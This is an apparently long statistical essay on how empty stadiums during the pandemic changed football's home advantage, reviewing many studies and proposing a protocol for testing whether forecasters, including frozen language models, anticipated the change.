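End-of-season incentives could bias the estimated effect of the missing crowd in either direction. By the last nine rounds, some clubs have nothing left to play for. If these clubs mostly host opponents who still need points, home results will suffer and the missing crowd will seem to matter more than it does. If they are mostly the visitors, it will seem to matter less. Schank and colleagues deal with this by comparing the closing rounds of 2019/20 with those of other seasons and adjusting for both teams' positions in the table. Their results held up when they also adjusted for the weekday, the weather, new coaches and European fixtures.

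Video assistant referees, who review goals, penalties and red cards on screen, arrived in the five biggest leagues between 2017 and 2019. If they corrected decisions that had favoured the home side, home advantage fell before the stadiums emptied, and anyone comparing the empty-stadium matches with older seasons would wrongly attribute that fall to the missing crowds. LCP puts the reduction at about 14%. But Rogerson, Knight and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of the effects of VAR on goals scored and home advantage*, found a statistically insignificant average change of only 0.02 goals per match in club competitions. *Video Assistant Referee and Home Field Advantage*, which uses the different times at which 16 countries introduced the system, also reports a negligible effect. That design is more convincing than a before-and-after comparison because countries still without video review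 show how home advantage was changing for other reasons.

Home advantage was already declining before the closure. In a 2020 working paper, Reade and colleagues traced the trend across 105 countries and territories back to about the end of the Second World War. They see a further decline in the 30 European leagues from 2017/18, and note that wins and goals after the restart did not necessarily depart from it. The change in yellow cards was clearer. Because of the earlier decline, a researcher who uses a ten-year average as the baseline will overstate the effect of the closure.

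Comparing the ghost games with earlier rounds of the same season largely avoids the effects of the long decline in home advantage and the arrival of video refereeing, but it compares summer matches at the end of a season with autumn and winter ones. Comparing them with the same rounds of earlier years has the opposite strengths and weaknesses, so both comparisons are worth making.

Forecasters knew about most of these changes too. Singleton and colleagues mentioned the packed schedule and the five substitutions in the same article in which they predicted fewer home wins. So a forecast of fewer home wins could rest partly on the schedule. One remedy is to ask each forecaster for a second forecast that assumes the same schedule and substitution rule but full stadiums. The difference between the two forecasts is the effect the forecaster attributes to the crowd.

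### The closed matches before the shutdown

The 160 earlier closed matches were the main evidence on empty stadiums before May 2020. They avoid most of the problems above but meet the second condition poorly, because authorities had closed most of these grounds to punish particular clubs.

In the 2020 working paper, Reade and colleagues scored a home win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and an away win as 0. Adjusting for the home team's strength that season, they estimated that playing behind closed doors lowered the average score by 0.14. When they also adjusted for the visitors' strength, the estimated drop shrank to 0.05, with a standard error of 0.04. The closed matches had tended to pair weak home teams with strong visitors, which accounted for most of the raw gap.

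For the published version, Reade and colleagues improved the comparison in three steps. First, they looked for matches between the same two teams at the same ground, with fans, no more than two calendar years before or after each closed match. They found at least one for 97 of the 160, and 183 in all. Second, they used the full set of matches to predict each result from the teams' current ratings, their strength that season and the referee. Third, they fitted this equation to the 280 selected matches:

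result = α + λ × closed + β × predicted result + error

The variable *closed* is 1 for a match without fans and 0 otherwise, so λ is the effect of playing without fans. The home team's margin fell by 0.235 goals without the predicted result in the equation and by 0.127 goals with it. The second estimate had a standard error of 0.143, so it was hardly more precise than the working paper's.

The effect on referees was much clearer. Visitors received about 20% fewer yellow cards behind closed doors, while the home teams' cards did not change significantly. In the smaller group of matches with data on fouls, fouls stayed about the same, but visitors received one fewer card for every 22 fouls they committed. This is good evidence that crowds influence referees, but it does not show how many goals that influence is worth, which is what Forecaster E got wrong.

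Some of the 160 matches took place in early 2020, when leagues were still playing but had shut out spectators because of the virus. These matches come close to removing only the crowd, because the closures were not punishments, players had not had a layoff, and teams were not allowed extra substitutions. Reade and colleagues report generally weaker effects in this group, but it is too small to be conclusive. They also warn against extending results from one-off closures to a long period without crowds, since referees and players may get used to empty stadiums.

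### Other candidates

| Break | What it removes | What else changes | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost games, 2020–21 | All spectators | Substitutions, calendar, layoff, behaviour during an epidemic | 4,153 in 30 European leagues |
| Single closed matches, mostly punishments | All spectators | Team strength, rivalry, perhaps the choice of referee | 160 since 2002 |
| Same-stadium derbies in Italy | Visitors' travel and unfamiliarity with the ground | Local rivalry | 128 in 22 seasons |
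| NBA bubble, 2020 | Spectators, travel and home venue | Long layoff, teams living on one site | 172 |
| NFL season, 2020 | Most or all spectators | Artificial crowd noise | 256 |
| Partial crowds, 2020–21 | Some spectators | Which leagues and clubs admit fans, and when | 969 in the same 30 leagues |

Same-stadium derbies are matches between two clubs that share a ground, such as Milan and Inter. Neither side travels and both know the pitch, but the nominal home team has most of the supporters. Forecaster A, who attributes none of home advantage to the crowd, should predict no home advantage in a derby, and Forecaster C should predict the full advantage. Ponzo and Scoppa (2014), in *Does the Home Advantage Depend on Crowd Support?*, found that playing at home raised the chance of winning by 15 to 16 percentage points in derbies and by about 25 in Serie A matches generally. They infer that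 the crowd supplies about 60% of home advantage. Their goal averages suggest a share of about 40%, since the home margin was 0.19 goals in derbies and 0.46 overall. The difference between derbies and other matches was not statistically significant.

Van de Ven (2011), in *Supporters are not necessary for the home advantage*, drew the opposite conclusion from derbies and from games without an audience. Ponzo and Scoppa object that the derby sample had only 64 matches and that the analysis did not use a regression to control for other influences on results. Derbies are also better evidence about crowds than about forecasters, because they happen every season and a correlation-based forecaster can learn the derby margin from past derbies without knowing what causes it.

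The NBA, North America's top basketball league, finished its 2019–20 season at a single closed site in Florida. This bubble fails as a test for a different reason. It removed the crowd, travel and the home arena all at once, so forecasters A, B and C would all predict a home advantage of zero.

The NFL, the American football league, kept its usual travel and venues in the 2020 season. The Ringer reports that home teams won 127 games, lost 128 and tied one, their first losing record in the league's history. But they had won only 132 the year before, when visitors outscored them on average, so there was little home advantage left to remove. Crowds may also affect American football differently from association football. Noise normally makes it hard for visiting players to hear their quarterback's signals, whereas the gap in penalties between home and visiting teams barely changed when the fans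 were gone. A forecaster that had learned how association football referees respond to crowds would not necessarily be able to predict the effect of removing fans from NFL games.

Admitting half the usual crowd can't be treated as removing half of the crowd's effect, so partial crowds are a poor way to measure how the effect grows with the number of spectators. In the European data, home advantage was higher in matches with restricted crowds than before the pandemic, and Schank and colleagues found it highest in the 2021/22 Bundesliga when stadiums were between a quarter and three quarters full. Perhaps the fans who got in were the most committed, or perhaps the clubs that could admit them differed from the rest.

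### A rule for rejecting a break

Take two rival forecasts for the new conditions and let g be the gap between them. Let d be the largest bias that the other changes could plausibly cause, and s the standard error of the measured result. Reject the break if

d + 2s ≥ g/2

because the result could then land nearer to the wrong forecast. The NBA bubble fails at once, since g is zero. For the Bundesliga restart, the data of Rogerson and colleagues give a standard deviation of about 1.8 goals per match, so s is 1.8/√81, or 0.2 goals. That is too large even to separate A from C, for whom g/2 is 0.13. With all 4,153 ghost games and the same standard deviation, 2s falls to about 0.06. The test can then separate A from C if the other changes moved home advantage by less than about 0.07 goals, but it can separate A from B only if they moved it by less than 0.01.

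## Measuring what the empty stadiums changed

The response ratio is the natural way to score a forecast of how much home advantage would shrink without crowds. It is the change the forecaster predicted divided by the change researchers measured. A ratio of 1 means the forecaster estimated the crowd's effect correctly, 0 means it expected no effect, and 2 means it expected twice the measured effect.

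The denominator is hard to estimate. A forecast is about the expected home margin in an empty stadium, which nobody can observe, so researchers have to estimate it from final scores. If their estimate of the effect is half its true size, a forecaster with a perfect model gets a ratio of 2 and appears to have overreacted.

### Estimates from pooled leagues

*Home advantage during the COVID-19 pandemic* (McCarrick, Bilalić and colleagues, 2021) compared matches before and after the shutdown, using 4,844 games from 15 leagues in 11 countries. According to the University of Leeds' *How empty stadiums affected football during pandemic*, home teams in the study outscored visitors by 0.29 goals a match with fans and by 0.15 without. Their lead in points fell from 0.39 to 0.22 a match.

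In *How does spectator presence affect football?*, Wunderlich, Weigelt and colleagues (2021) compared 1,006 matches played without spectators, from ten leagues in six countries, with two sets of earlier matches. Compared with matches from earlier in the same season, the home margin fell by 0.05 goals, or about a sixth. Compared with ten seasons of matches, after allowing for a steady decline over the decade, it fell by 0.11 goals, or about a third. The estimates differ because home advantage was already low in the autumn of 2019. The longer comparison is better if that dip was chance, and the shorter one is better if something had really changed. Wunderlich and colleagues lean towards chance, partly because betting odds had not moved during the dip. But a test of the betting market can't use that argument, because the market's odds would then influence the choice of estimate used to judge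 them.

*Do Fans Impact Sports Outcomes?* (Cross and Uhrig, 2023) reports the largest of these estimates. In the top divisions of England, Germany, Italy and Spain, the home margin fell from 0.387 goals to 0.174. The baseline goes back to 2009, so the long decline in home advantage probably inflates the estimate.

Forecaster B, who credited the crowd with half of home advantage, predicted a fall of 0.13 goals. Its response ratio depends heavily on which estimate goes in the denominator:

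| Estimate | Full stadiums | Empty stadiums | Fall | Response ratio of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarrick and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.9 |
| Wunderlich and colleagues, same season | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 2.7 |
| Wunderlich and colleagues, ten seasons | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 1.2 |
| Cross and Uhrig | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.6 |

These estimates conflict less than they seem to. Wunderlich and colleagues' same-season estimate has a standard error of 0.064, so its 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.08 goals to a loss of 0.17. Cross and Uhrig's interval runs from a loss of 0.02 to a loss of 0.41. A true loss of 0.13 goals fits both intervals, even though only Cross and Uhrig reported a significant effect.

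Cross and Uhrig reduced the noise by also measuring expected goals, which are the sum of each shot's probability of going in, based on similar past shots. A team with four shots at 25% each has one expected goal, however many it scores. The home margin varies less from match to match in expected goals than in real goals (a standard deviation of 1.15 against 1.83), so a researcher who uses real goals needs about two and a half times as many matches for the same precision. The home margin in expected goals fell by 64%, from 0.307 to 0.110. With controls for the weather, travel, team form and local COVID-19 cases, the fall was 0.181, still more than twice its standard error. The expected-goals data begin in 2017, which also removes most of the problem with the long decline. This is probably the best evidence that home teams in the big leagues played worse without a crowd. However, it covers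 only 408 matches without fans, and it measures chances, while most forecasts are about results.

Bryson, Dolton and colleagues (2021), in *Causal effects of an absent crowd on performances and refereeing decisions*, took the widest view, with 6,481 matches from 23 leagues in 17 countries, all from the 2019/20 season. Of these, 1,498 had no spectators. The share of home wins fell from 43.8% to 41.2%. They then fitted this equation:

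outcome = β₁ × closed + β₂ × attendance + home team + away team + referee + error

Neither β₁ nor β₂ was significant for home wins or goal difference, and Bryson and colleagues conclude that the missing crowd did not affect the score. The equation doesn't quite support that, because it also includes attendance. β₁ is therefore only the extra effect of closing the doors, beyond what the usual relation between crowd size and results would predict. Attendance is measured in tens of thousands and averaged about 13,500 before the shutdown, so the full effect of removing an average crowd is β₁ − 1.35β₂. That combined effect could matter even if neither coefficient is significant.

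Counting studies does not settle the question either, because the studies draw on many of the same matches. In *The cauldron has cooled down*, Leitner, Daumann and colleagues (2022) rated the conclusions of 26 studies on a scale from 1 (home advantage strongly increased) to 7 (strongly reduced). The mean was 5.8, close to the 6 that stands for "decreased". But every study described so far in this section includes the 80 or so Bundesliga ghost games from the summer of 2020, so if those games were a fluke, they skewed the results of all these studies.

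### A model built for goals

Benz and Lopez (2020), in *Estimating the change in soccer's home advantage during the Covid-19 pandemic*, objected to the method of most of this research. Linear regression treats the goal margin as a continuous quantity, whereas goals are small whole numbers. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that occur at some average rate, suits them better. The bivariate version models both teams' goals together:

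log λ₁ = μ + T × before + T′ × after + attack(home) + defence(away)

log λ₂ = μ + attack(away) + defence(home)

log λ₃ = γ

The home team's expected goals are λ₁ + λ₃ and the visitors' are λ₂ + λ₃. μ is the general level of scoring in a league and season. Each team has an attack value and a defence value, and a higher defence value means the team concedes more. The variable *before* is 1 for matches before the restart and *after* is 1 for matches since, so T is home advantage with a crowd and T′ is home advantage without one. λ₃ allows the two scores to rise and fall together. They barely did in the data, so Benz and Lopez set λ₃ to zero for goals, which leaves two separate Poisson models. They kept it for yellow cards because a match with many cards for one team tends to have many for the other.

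Playing at home multiplies a team's expected goals by e^T. If the visitors can expect 1.2 goals and T is 0.25, an equally good home team can expect 1.2 × e^0.25, or 1.54, so the home advantage is 0.34 goals.

Benz and Lopez fitted the model separately to each of 17 leagues, using about five seasons of matches. They used Bayesian methods, which produce a probability for each possible value of T and T′ and therefore a probability that home advantage fell.

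To support their choice of model, Benz and Lopez simulated 1,800 seasons with a known home advantage and tried to recover it. The Poisson model missed by 0.05 to 0.08 goals on average and linear regression by 0.38 to 0.55. The regression's errors largely cancelled out, averaging at most 0.14 goals in any setting, so they look more like noise than bias. The noise probably arises because Benz and Lopez took home advantage from the intercept of an equation that has a separate effect for every home team and every away team. Under the usual coding, that intercept describes one reference team and depends mainly on its 38 matches. If the margins of single matches vary by about 1.6 goals, such an estimate will miss by about 0.4 on average, while a plain average over all 380 matches would miss by less than 0.1. The earlier pandemic studies mostly estimated the change in home advantage from an indicator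 for empty stadiums, not from an intercept, so the simulation is weak evidence about their accuracy.

The Poisson model can capture almost none of any rise in visitors' scoring after the restart, because T′ appears only in the home team's equation and μ is the same for the whole season. Cross and Uhrig found that about half of the fall in the home margin came from extra goals by visitors. This limitation may be one reason Benz and Lopez found a smaller effect. They convert their typical change across leagues into a fall from 0.317 to 0.243 goals a match, or 23%, which would give forecaster B a response ratio of 1.8.

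### What an average over leagues hides

Benz and Lopez emphasize the differences between leagues more than that average. Their estimate of home advantage fell in 11 leagues and rose in six. In seven leagues, they put the probability of a fall above 90%.

| League | Matches after restart | T (before) | T′ (after) | Probability of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 63 | 0.161 | −0.202 | 0.999 |
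| Germany, first division | 82 | 0.239 | −0.024 | 0.995 |
| Spain, first division | 110 | 0.306 | 0.149 | 0.959 |
| England, first division | 92 | 0.246 | 0.264 | 0.416 |
| Germany, second division | 81 | 0.191 | 0.249 | 0.266 |
| Italy, first division | 124 | 0.204 | 0.292 | 0.125 |
| Switzerland | 65 | 0.180 | 0.362 | 0.043 |

A study that pools these leagues assumes that removing the crowd had the same effect in all of them. If the effect differed between leagues, the pooled estimate does not describe any single league. A forecaster who predicted a large fall in Germany and none in England would have been right about both, but both predictions would look wrong when compared with the pooled average.

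But with so few matches per league, some of the differences between leagues must be luck. The probabilities that Benz and Lopez report imply a standard error of about 0.1 for the change in a typical league, and the 17 estimated changes have a standard deviation of 0.14. Since variances add, chance would account for about half of the variance between leagues. A sensible estimate for one league is therefore roughly halfway between its own figure and the average. For the Bundesliga, that means a drop in T of about 0.17 instead of 0.26, so some home advantage probably survived there.

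Pooling also combines leagues that played in empty stadiums with leagues that admitted limited crowds. Denmark, Russia and Switzerland, which finished the season with limited crowds, show no clear fall in T. Excluding them increases the average drop from 0.07 to 0.09. *Home advantage mediated (HAM) by referee bias and team performance during covid*, which covers 12 leagues, reports the same pattern and excludes leagues with partial crowds from its main analysis because they shrink the measured loss.

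Germany also stood out in studies that used other methods. Konaka (2021), in *Home advantage of European major football leagues under COVID-19 pandemic*, compared teams in pairs to correct for uneven schedules, and found a negative home advantage in Germany and no significant change in England. *Losing the Home Field Advantage When Playing Behind Closed Doors During COVID-19* describes a check for luck in Germany, Spain, England and Italy, using a million random samples of matches. German home teams took as small a share of the points as they did in the ghost games in only 0.1% of the samples, and Germany was the only one of the four countries where home teams' share fell by more than chance would explain. These results rule out some errors of method, but they come from the same few German matches. A league picked from many because its result was extreme is also likely to look less extreme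 later.

### The two German divisions

The effect of empty stadiums looked less extreme later. *COVID-19, Home Advantage in Professional Soccer, and Betting Market Efficiency* (Fischer and Haucap, 2021) covers the top two German divisions through the whole next season, when teams played almost entirely in empty stadiums.

| Share of home wins | Before the closure | End of 2019/20 | 2020/21 |
|---|---|---|---|
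| First division | 44.67% | 32.53% | 42.16% |
| Second division | 41.58% | 43.21% | 45.10% |
| Both | 43.12% | 37.80% | 43.63% |

The bottom row shows how pooling can mislead even within one country. The first division had a significant fall of 12 percentage points and the second division had no fall, but the pooled fall of five points is not significant and matches neither division's result.

Fischer and Haucap attribute the recovery to players getting used to empty stadiums. In their regression, playing at home was initially worth almost half a point less than before the closure, and the loss shrank by 0.016 points with each round, which would erase it after about 29 rounds. Teams that were used to big crowds recovered more slowly, although this result is significant only at the 10% level. The regressions enter each match twice, once for each team. Wunderlich and colleagues criticise another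 ghost-game study, by Vincenzo Scoppa, for doing this. They argue that because three points for one team always mean none for the other, the second entry adds little information but can make the result look more certain.

Bryson and colleagues looked for the same adjustment across 17 countries and did not find it. Fischer and Haucap reply that Bundesliga stadiums are usually much fuller, so its players had more to get used to. Alternatively, home teams may have been unlucky in the first 83 matches and had more normal results in the next 300. We cannot tell from the data which explanation is right, but they imply different forecasts. If players adapted, the right forecast was a large loss of home advantage that faded over the season, but if the early results were partly luck, it was a smaller, steadier loss. In the second case, a forecaster who matched the results of May and June 2020 was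 also lucky.

### Yellow cards and results

The usual explanation of the crowd's effect is that spectators' shouting leads referees to punish visitors more, and that these punishments worsen the visitors' goal difference. There is much better evidence for the first step than for the second.

In the matches studied by Wunderlich and colleagues, away teams received 0.33 more yellow cards per match than home teams with spectators present and 0.15 fewer without them. This shift of almost half a card was more than seven times its standard error, while the shift in goals was smaller than its standard error. Bryson and colleagues also found a clear change of about a third of a card, but no significant change in scores.

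Changes in yellow cards did not always match changes in results. According to Fischer and Haucap, the difference in yellow cards shifted against home teams by 0.46 cards in Germany's first division and 0.47 in its second. Home wins fell only in the first division, though they should have fallen in both if cards decided matches. Benz and Lopez report something similar in Portugal, where the home side's advantage in cards almost certainly shrank while its estimated advantage in goals grew.

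Wunderlich and colleagues point out that there is no objective record of fouls, so a change in cards may reflect how players behaved rather than how referees judged them. The studies also disagree about whose cards changed. Bryson and colleagues found fewer cards for visitors, whereas *No Fans–No Pressure* reports that yellow cards for fouls rose for home teams and did not change for visitors, which would mean that crowds had protected the home side without harming the visitors.

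McCarrick and colleagues tested how much of the change came from how the teams played. Home teams without fans had 0.7 fewer corners and 1.3 fewer shots per match, and a team that attacks less may have to foul more. When the researchers controlled for attacking dominance, the effect on yellow cards became much weaker and the effect on red cards was no longer significant. The University of Leeds quotes Dane McCarrick as concluding that the fans' influence on referees "mostly disappears when the style of play is taken into account". This is true of the fans' direct influence, but if their absence made home teams attack less, holding attacks constant removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

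The home side's weaker attacks may better explain how crowds affect results. In the data of Wunderlich and colleagues, the home side's advantage in shots fell by 56%, far more than its advantage in goals. They suggest that home crowds yell for shots and players respond by taking poor ones, so losing those shots has little effect on the score. Cross and Uhrig's figures count against this, at least in the four biggest leagues, because the home side's advantage in expected goals, which give poor shots little weight, fell by 64%.

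Singleton and colleagues' first forecast relied on referees' decisions affecting match results. Its prediction about cards was far more accurate than its implied estimate of the loss to home teams.

### When the crowds came back

The return of crowds provides a second test. If removing spectators lowered home advantage, bringing them back should restore it. A drop followed by a recovery would be harder to attribute to coincidence than a drop alone.

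Alan Jackson, writing in the statistics magazine *Significance*, tracked the ratio of home wins to away wins in the top four English divisions up to the 2024/25 season. In the Premier League, the ratio averaged 1.68 before 2020, fell to 0.94 in 2020/21, rose to 1.26 when the fans returned, and was back at its previous level in 2022/23. In the three lower divisions, it fell by 18% to 29% without fans and then returned to roughly its old level. The pattern fits a crowd effect well. Jackson goes further and concludes that home advantage in the Premier League is due solely to the fans, arguing that their absence was the only difference between 2020/21 and earlier seasons.

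This is hard to reconcile with Premier League results from the summer of 2020, which barely changed although the stadiums were just as empty. Benz and Lopez had only 92 of those matches, but that is enough to make it very unlikely that the whole home advantage had vanished. Something else, perhaps only luck, must have contributed to the following season's drop. The Bundesliga poses the opposite problem, because its home teams recovered most of their advantage while the stands were still empty.

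Jackson's baseline also exaggerates the fall. The ratio of 1.68 is an average since 1992, and in 2016 and 2019 it was only 1.4. A single season's ratio is also noisy. The 163 home wins and 129 away wins in 2021/22 are compatible with a true ratio between about 1.0 and 1.6. If 2020/21 had a similar number of decisive matches, the rise from 0.94 that season to 1.26 the next is slightly less than two standard errors.

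Jackson tested whether familiarity with the ground matters by looking at four clubs that moved to new stadiums and took their fans with them. Their combined ratio was 1.59 in the three seasons before the move and 1.64 in the three after. But he left out the season of the move, when the new ground would have been least familiar. Amateur football provides better evidence that something besides the crowd contributes to home advantage. Wunderlich and colleagues collected 5,624 matches from a low German division that hardly anyone watches. Home teams there gained 0.36 points more per match than visitors, about the same as professional teams in empty stadiums.

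Argentina banned visiting supporters for more than ten years because of violence, and the pandemic then kept home supporters out too. *Visitors Out!* (Fioravanti, Delbianco and Tohmé, 2023) analysed more than 20 years of matches and found that the ban on visitors helped only the top five teams, and only for about two years. Without either group of supporters, home advantage became a disadvantage for most teams. This suggests that home supporters matter much more than visiting ones, although other effects of the pandemic may have contributed to the later reversal.

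Home advantage returned less smoothly in the Bundesliga than in England. Nufer and Stickel (2025), in *From Ghost Games to the Return of the Crowd*, divided 1,530 matches from five seasons into seven phases of attendance. They found that home advantage in the 2021/22 season was significantly larger than before the pandemic while stadiums were only partly full, and that it shrank as the crowds grew. They argue that players had become used to silence, so even a modest crowd felt like a big one.

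That finding depends on the model. In a regression that includes each match twice, once for each team, the return of spectators has no significant effect in any phase of the season. Schank and colleagues used eight seasons and found that the average goal difference in 2021/22 was the same as before the pandemic, despite the higher home advantage in medium-full stadiums. A forecast that home advantage would return to its old level in August 2021 would therefore have been about right by one analysis and too low by another, although both use the same season's results.

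## Scoring the forecasts and ruling out other explanations

Since sound analyses of the same matches can disagree, researchers should choose their estimate of the change before they look at how any forecaster did. They should also fix the scoring date in advance. In the four leagues that Hegarty and Whelan studied, the estimated loss of home advantage was more than 0.5 goals after the first 80 matches behind closed doors and was still above 0.5 after 120, but by the end of the 2020–21 season it was 0.128. Forecaster C, who predicted a loss of 0.26 goals, would have ranked first after 120 matches, but Forecaster B, who predicted 0.13, ranks first on the full data.

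### The protocol

A test of foresight needs forecasts that nobody can revise later. The procedure has five steps.

1. Freeze the forecaster. Save a copy from before the break, including its parameters, code, data and any prompt. Nobody can freeze a market or a person, so for these the researcher needs time-stamped forecasts.
2. Give the frozen copy the news of the break and record its first forecasts. Ask for two versions of each, one for an empty stadium and one for a full stadium with everything else about the restart unchanged.
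3. As results come in, feed them to the frozen copy as inputs and record its later forecasts, without changing its parameters.
4. Retrain a second copy on the new results and record its forecasts too.
5. Compare all of these with a no-change rule that keeps home advantage at 0.26 goals, a full-removal rule that sets it to zero, and a model refitted to the matches after the break.

Comparing the retrained copy with the one that keeps the old formula shows how a forecaster updates. A rating system can lower its forecasts for home teams without a change to its formula, because its inputs include recent results. If only the retrained copy improves, the old formula probably could not represent the change.

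First forecasts can be recorded only for a short time. When the Premier League resumed on 17 June 2020, forecasters had already seen a month of German ghost games, so only a model frozen before those games could still make a first forecast. A researcher who runs such a model years later also has to keep it off the web. *ForecastGym* (2026) reports that one search tool, used after the event, revealed the answers to 87% of 60 settled questions, and to 60% of them even with a date filter.

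Language models also give different answers to identical requests. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had models predict the results of economics experiments from the researchers' registered plans. When she repeated the requests, GPT-5.1's forecasts changed by an average of 0.040 standard deviations of the outcome, and the newer GPT-6 Astra's changed by 0.011. Averaging several runs reduces this noise.

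The no-change and full-removal rules require no knowledge of crowds, so a forecaster that cannot beat both has given little evidence of such knowledge. The refitted model shows how accurate a forecaster could have been if it had known the new home advantage from the start. Any model looks too accurate on the matches used to fit it, so the researcher should fit this one to half of the matches, score it on the other half, and swap the halves.

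### Two scores

The numerator of the response ratio is the forecast for a full stadium minus the forecast for an empty one, using the paired forecasts from step 2. Dividing it by the measured drop of 0.128 goals gives a ratio of 0 for Forecaster A, 1.0 for B and 2.0 for C.

The second score uses the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared gap between forecast and result:

relative error = (forecaster's MSE − refitted model's MSE) / (no-change rule's MSE − refitted model's MSE)

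The relative error is 0 for a forecaster as good as the refitted model and 1 for a forecaster who does no better than ignoring the break. If forecasts differ only in home advantage, the relative error is (1 − response ratio)². A forecaster who predicts half of the drop therefore has a relative error of 0.25 and has removed three quarters of the avoidable error. A forecaster who predicts one and a half times the drop also gets 0.25, so the response ratio is needed to show whether the predicted drop was too small or too large.

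### Why overall accuracy hides the answer

Most published comparisons of forecasters use overall accuracy, which is nearly useless for judging whether they understood the effect of empty stadiums. Goal margins have a standard deviation of about 1.8, or a variance of about 3.24. Hegarty and Whelan's regression explains 21% of that variance, almost all of it through ratings of team strength, so the ratings reduce the squared error by about 0.7 per match. Misjudging home advantage by 0.13 goals adds only 0.017 to the squared error, about one-fortieth as much.

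A forecaster that ignored the closure could therefore beat one that predicted its effect perfectly, just by having slightly better team ratings. Raising the explained share from 21% to 22% lowers squared error by 0.032, about twice what the wrong home advantage adds. Even if two forecasters used identical ratings, the difference in their squared errors would take about 2,400 ghost games to reach two standard errors, more than the 1,862 matches with few or no spectators in Hegarty and Whelan's data.

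One remedy is to give more weight in the score to the part of the forecast that the news should affect. Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2024) designed such a score in *Context is Key* for forecasts that combine a series of numbers with a text. In one of their tasks, the text includes the news that a cash machine will be temporarily out of service, and errors in that period count for more. This works when the news affects only some dates, but it doesn't help with ghost games, because the crowd's absence affects every match and team strength still dominates each result.

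A better method is to run the same regression on the forecasts as on the results. The researcher regresses each forecaster's predicted margins on team strength, league and an indicator for closed matches. The indicator's coefficient is the change the forecaster predicted. Predicted margins don't have the random variation that luck adds to results, so a few rounds are enough to estimate this coefficient well. Nearly all the uncertainty in the response ratio therefore comes from the measured change.

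### How many matches it takes

The measured drop of 0.128 goals has a standard error of 0.050, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.23. The table compares four possible forecasts with the measured drop.

| Predicted drop | Response ratio | Distance from the measured drop, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.15 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.26 (full removal) | 2.0 | 2.6 |

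The data are hard to reconcile with no change in home advantage. A total loss looks equally unlikely in the table, but the case against it is weaker because the 0.26 goals that C expected to disappear are also an estimate, with a standard error of 0.053. Subtracting the drop leaves 0.131 goals of home advantage. If the two errors were independent, that remainder would have a standard error of 0.073, putting it only 1.8 standard errors from zero. The true figure is likely somewhat higher, because overestimating the old home advantage also inflates the drop, so the errors probably cancel in part. The 0.26 is the estimate for England, and Hegarty and Whelan's estimates for the other three leagues are 0.02 to 0.10 goals higher, which leaves more home advantage after the same drop.

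There are too few matches here to show whether a forecaster who predicted a drop of 0.10 did better than one who predicted 0.15. The forecasts differ by 0.05 goals, which is one standard error. Halving the standard error, so that the gap equals two, would take four times as many matches, or about 7,400 in nearly empty stadiums and 9,900 in ordinary ones. The 30 European leagues together played only 4,153 ghost games. Four times as many matches might still not be enough, because the result could easily land midway between the two forecasts. The rule for rejecting a break requires half the gap to equal two standard errors, which would take sixteen times the original number of matches. Using expected goals would reduce either requirement by a factor of about two and a half, but only for a forecast of chances created.

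The uncertainty looks larger when expressed as a response ratio. Forecaster B's ratio is 1.0, but it ranges from about 0.6 to 4.4 over the confidence interval for the drop. Researchers should therefore report the predicted and measured drops in goals, with the standard error, alongside the ratio.

Vivalt handles the same problem by squaring the gap between the forecast and the reported effect for each experiment, then subtracting the square of the effect's standard error to account for noise. Across 538 questions from 19 papers, this lowers GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error from 0.024 to 0.015, so more than a third of its apparent error was noise in the experiments. In football, the amount subtracted would be 0.050², or 0.0025. The forecasts of 0.10 and 0.15 have squared errors of only 0.0008 and 0.0005, well below what a perfect forecaster would get on average, so this evidence gives no basis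 for choosing between them.

### Thousands of matches, one break

All of this treats the matches as separate pieces of evidence, but the ghost games have a common origin. Anything else that altered home advantage in 2020 altered it in many of them at once. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, explain the consequence with two groups, only one of which receives a treatment. Each group has a shock of its own, ω₁ for the treated group and ω₂ for the other. However many individuals the researcher observes, the difference between the groups' averages settles at

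treatment effect + ω₁ − ω₂

The usual standard error is correct for this sum but too small for the treatment effect alone, because adding more individuals does not average out a shock they all share.

Suppose the other changes in a typical year move home advantage by about 0.05 goals in either direction. Combining this with the sampling error gives a standard error of √(0.050² + 0.050²), or 0.071, and widens the 95% interval to between −0.01 and 0.27. That interval includes both no change and a total loss of home advantage. More ghost games would reduce only the sampling error, so even with a million of them the standard error would still be about 0.05.

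In a simulation with one treated unit and 100 untreated ones, Alvarez and colleagues found that a standard test, which should raise a false alarm 5% of the time, raised one 84% of the time. With five treated units, the rate was still 15%. The 30 European leagues amount to far fewer than 30 treated units, because they closed their gates in response to the same virus and mostly at the same time.

Researchers have to estimate the size of the shared shock from data outside the closed matches, using either untreated units or earlier periods. Hardly any leagues kept their gates fully open in 2020, so for football they have to rely mainly on earlier periods, measuring how much home advantage varied from season to season before the pandemic. That assumes 2020 was an ordinary year apart from the empty stands, which is doubtful.

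### Rival explanations

Passing or failing the test does not prove whether a forecaster models the mechanism, but the researcher can test most of the other explanations for the result.

| Result | Other explanation | Check | Sign that the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Leakage: the forecaster had access to ghost-game results | Alter the news so that the stadiums stay full | It still forecasts a reduced home advantage |
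| Pass | It copied the market's odds | Withhold the odds, or alter them | Its accuracy disappears, or its forecasts follow the altered odds |
| Pass | It shrinks every effect | Ask about changes that should remove all of home advantage, or none | It predicts a similar reduction each time |
| Pass | A person overrode it | Score the output before and after editing | Only the edited forecast is right |
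| Failure | It had no input for crowds | Inspect the inputs, then supply the news | It had no way to receive the news, or improves once it does |
| Failure | Right direction, wrong size | Ask about several crowd sizes, and about cards as well as goals | Its forecasts respond to the crowd throughout, but too much or too little |
| Failure | Something else changed at the same time | Look at outcomes that crowds cannot affect, and at what happened when crowds returned | Those outcomes moved too, or the change did not reverse |

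### Withholding and altering the news

The easiest check is to run the frozen copy with and without the news of the closed gates. A model that takes only past results and team ratings will produce the same forecast both times. It was certain to fail, so its failure doesn't show what it would have done with the news. Failing to react is only informative if the forecaster received the news and the news was useful for the forecast. Williams and colleagues checked the second condition by asking human reviewers whether each text should improve the forecast, and the reviewers agreed in 95% of cases.

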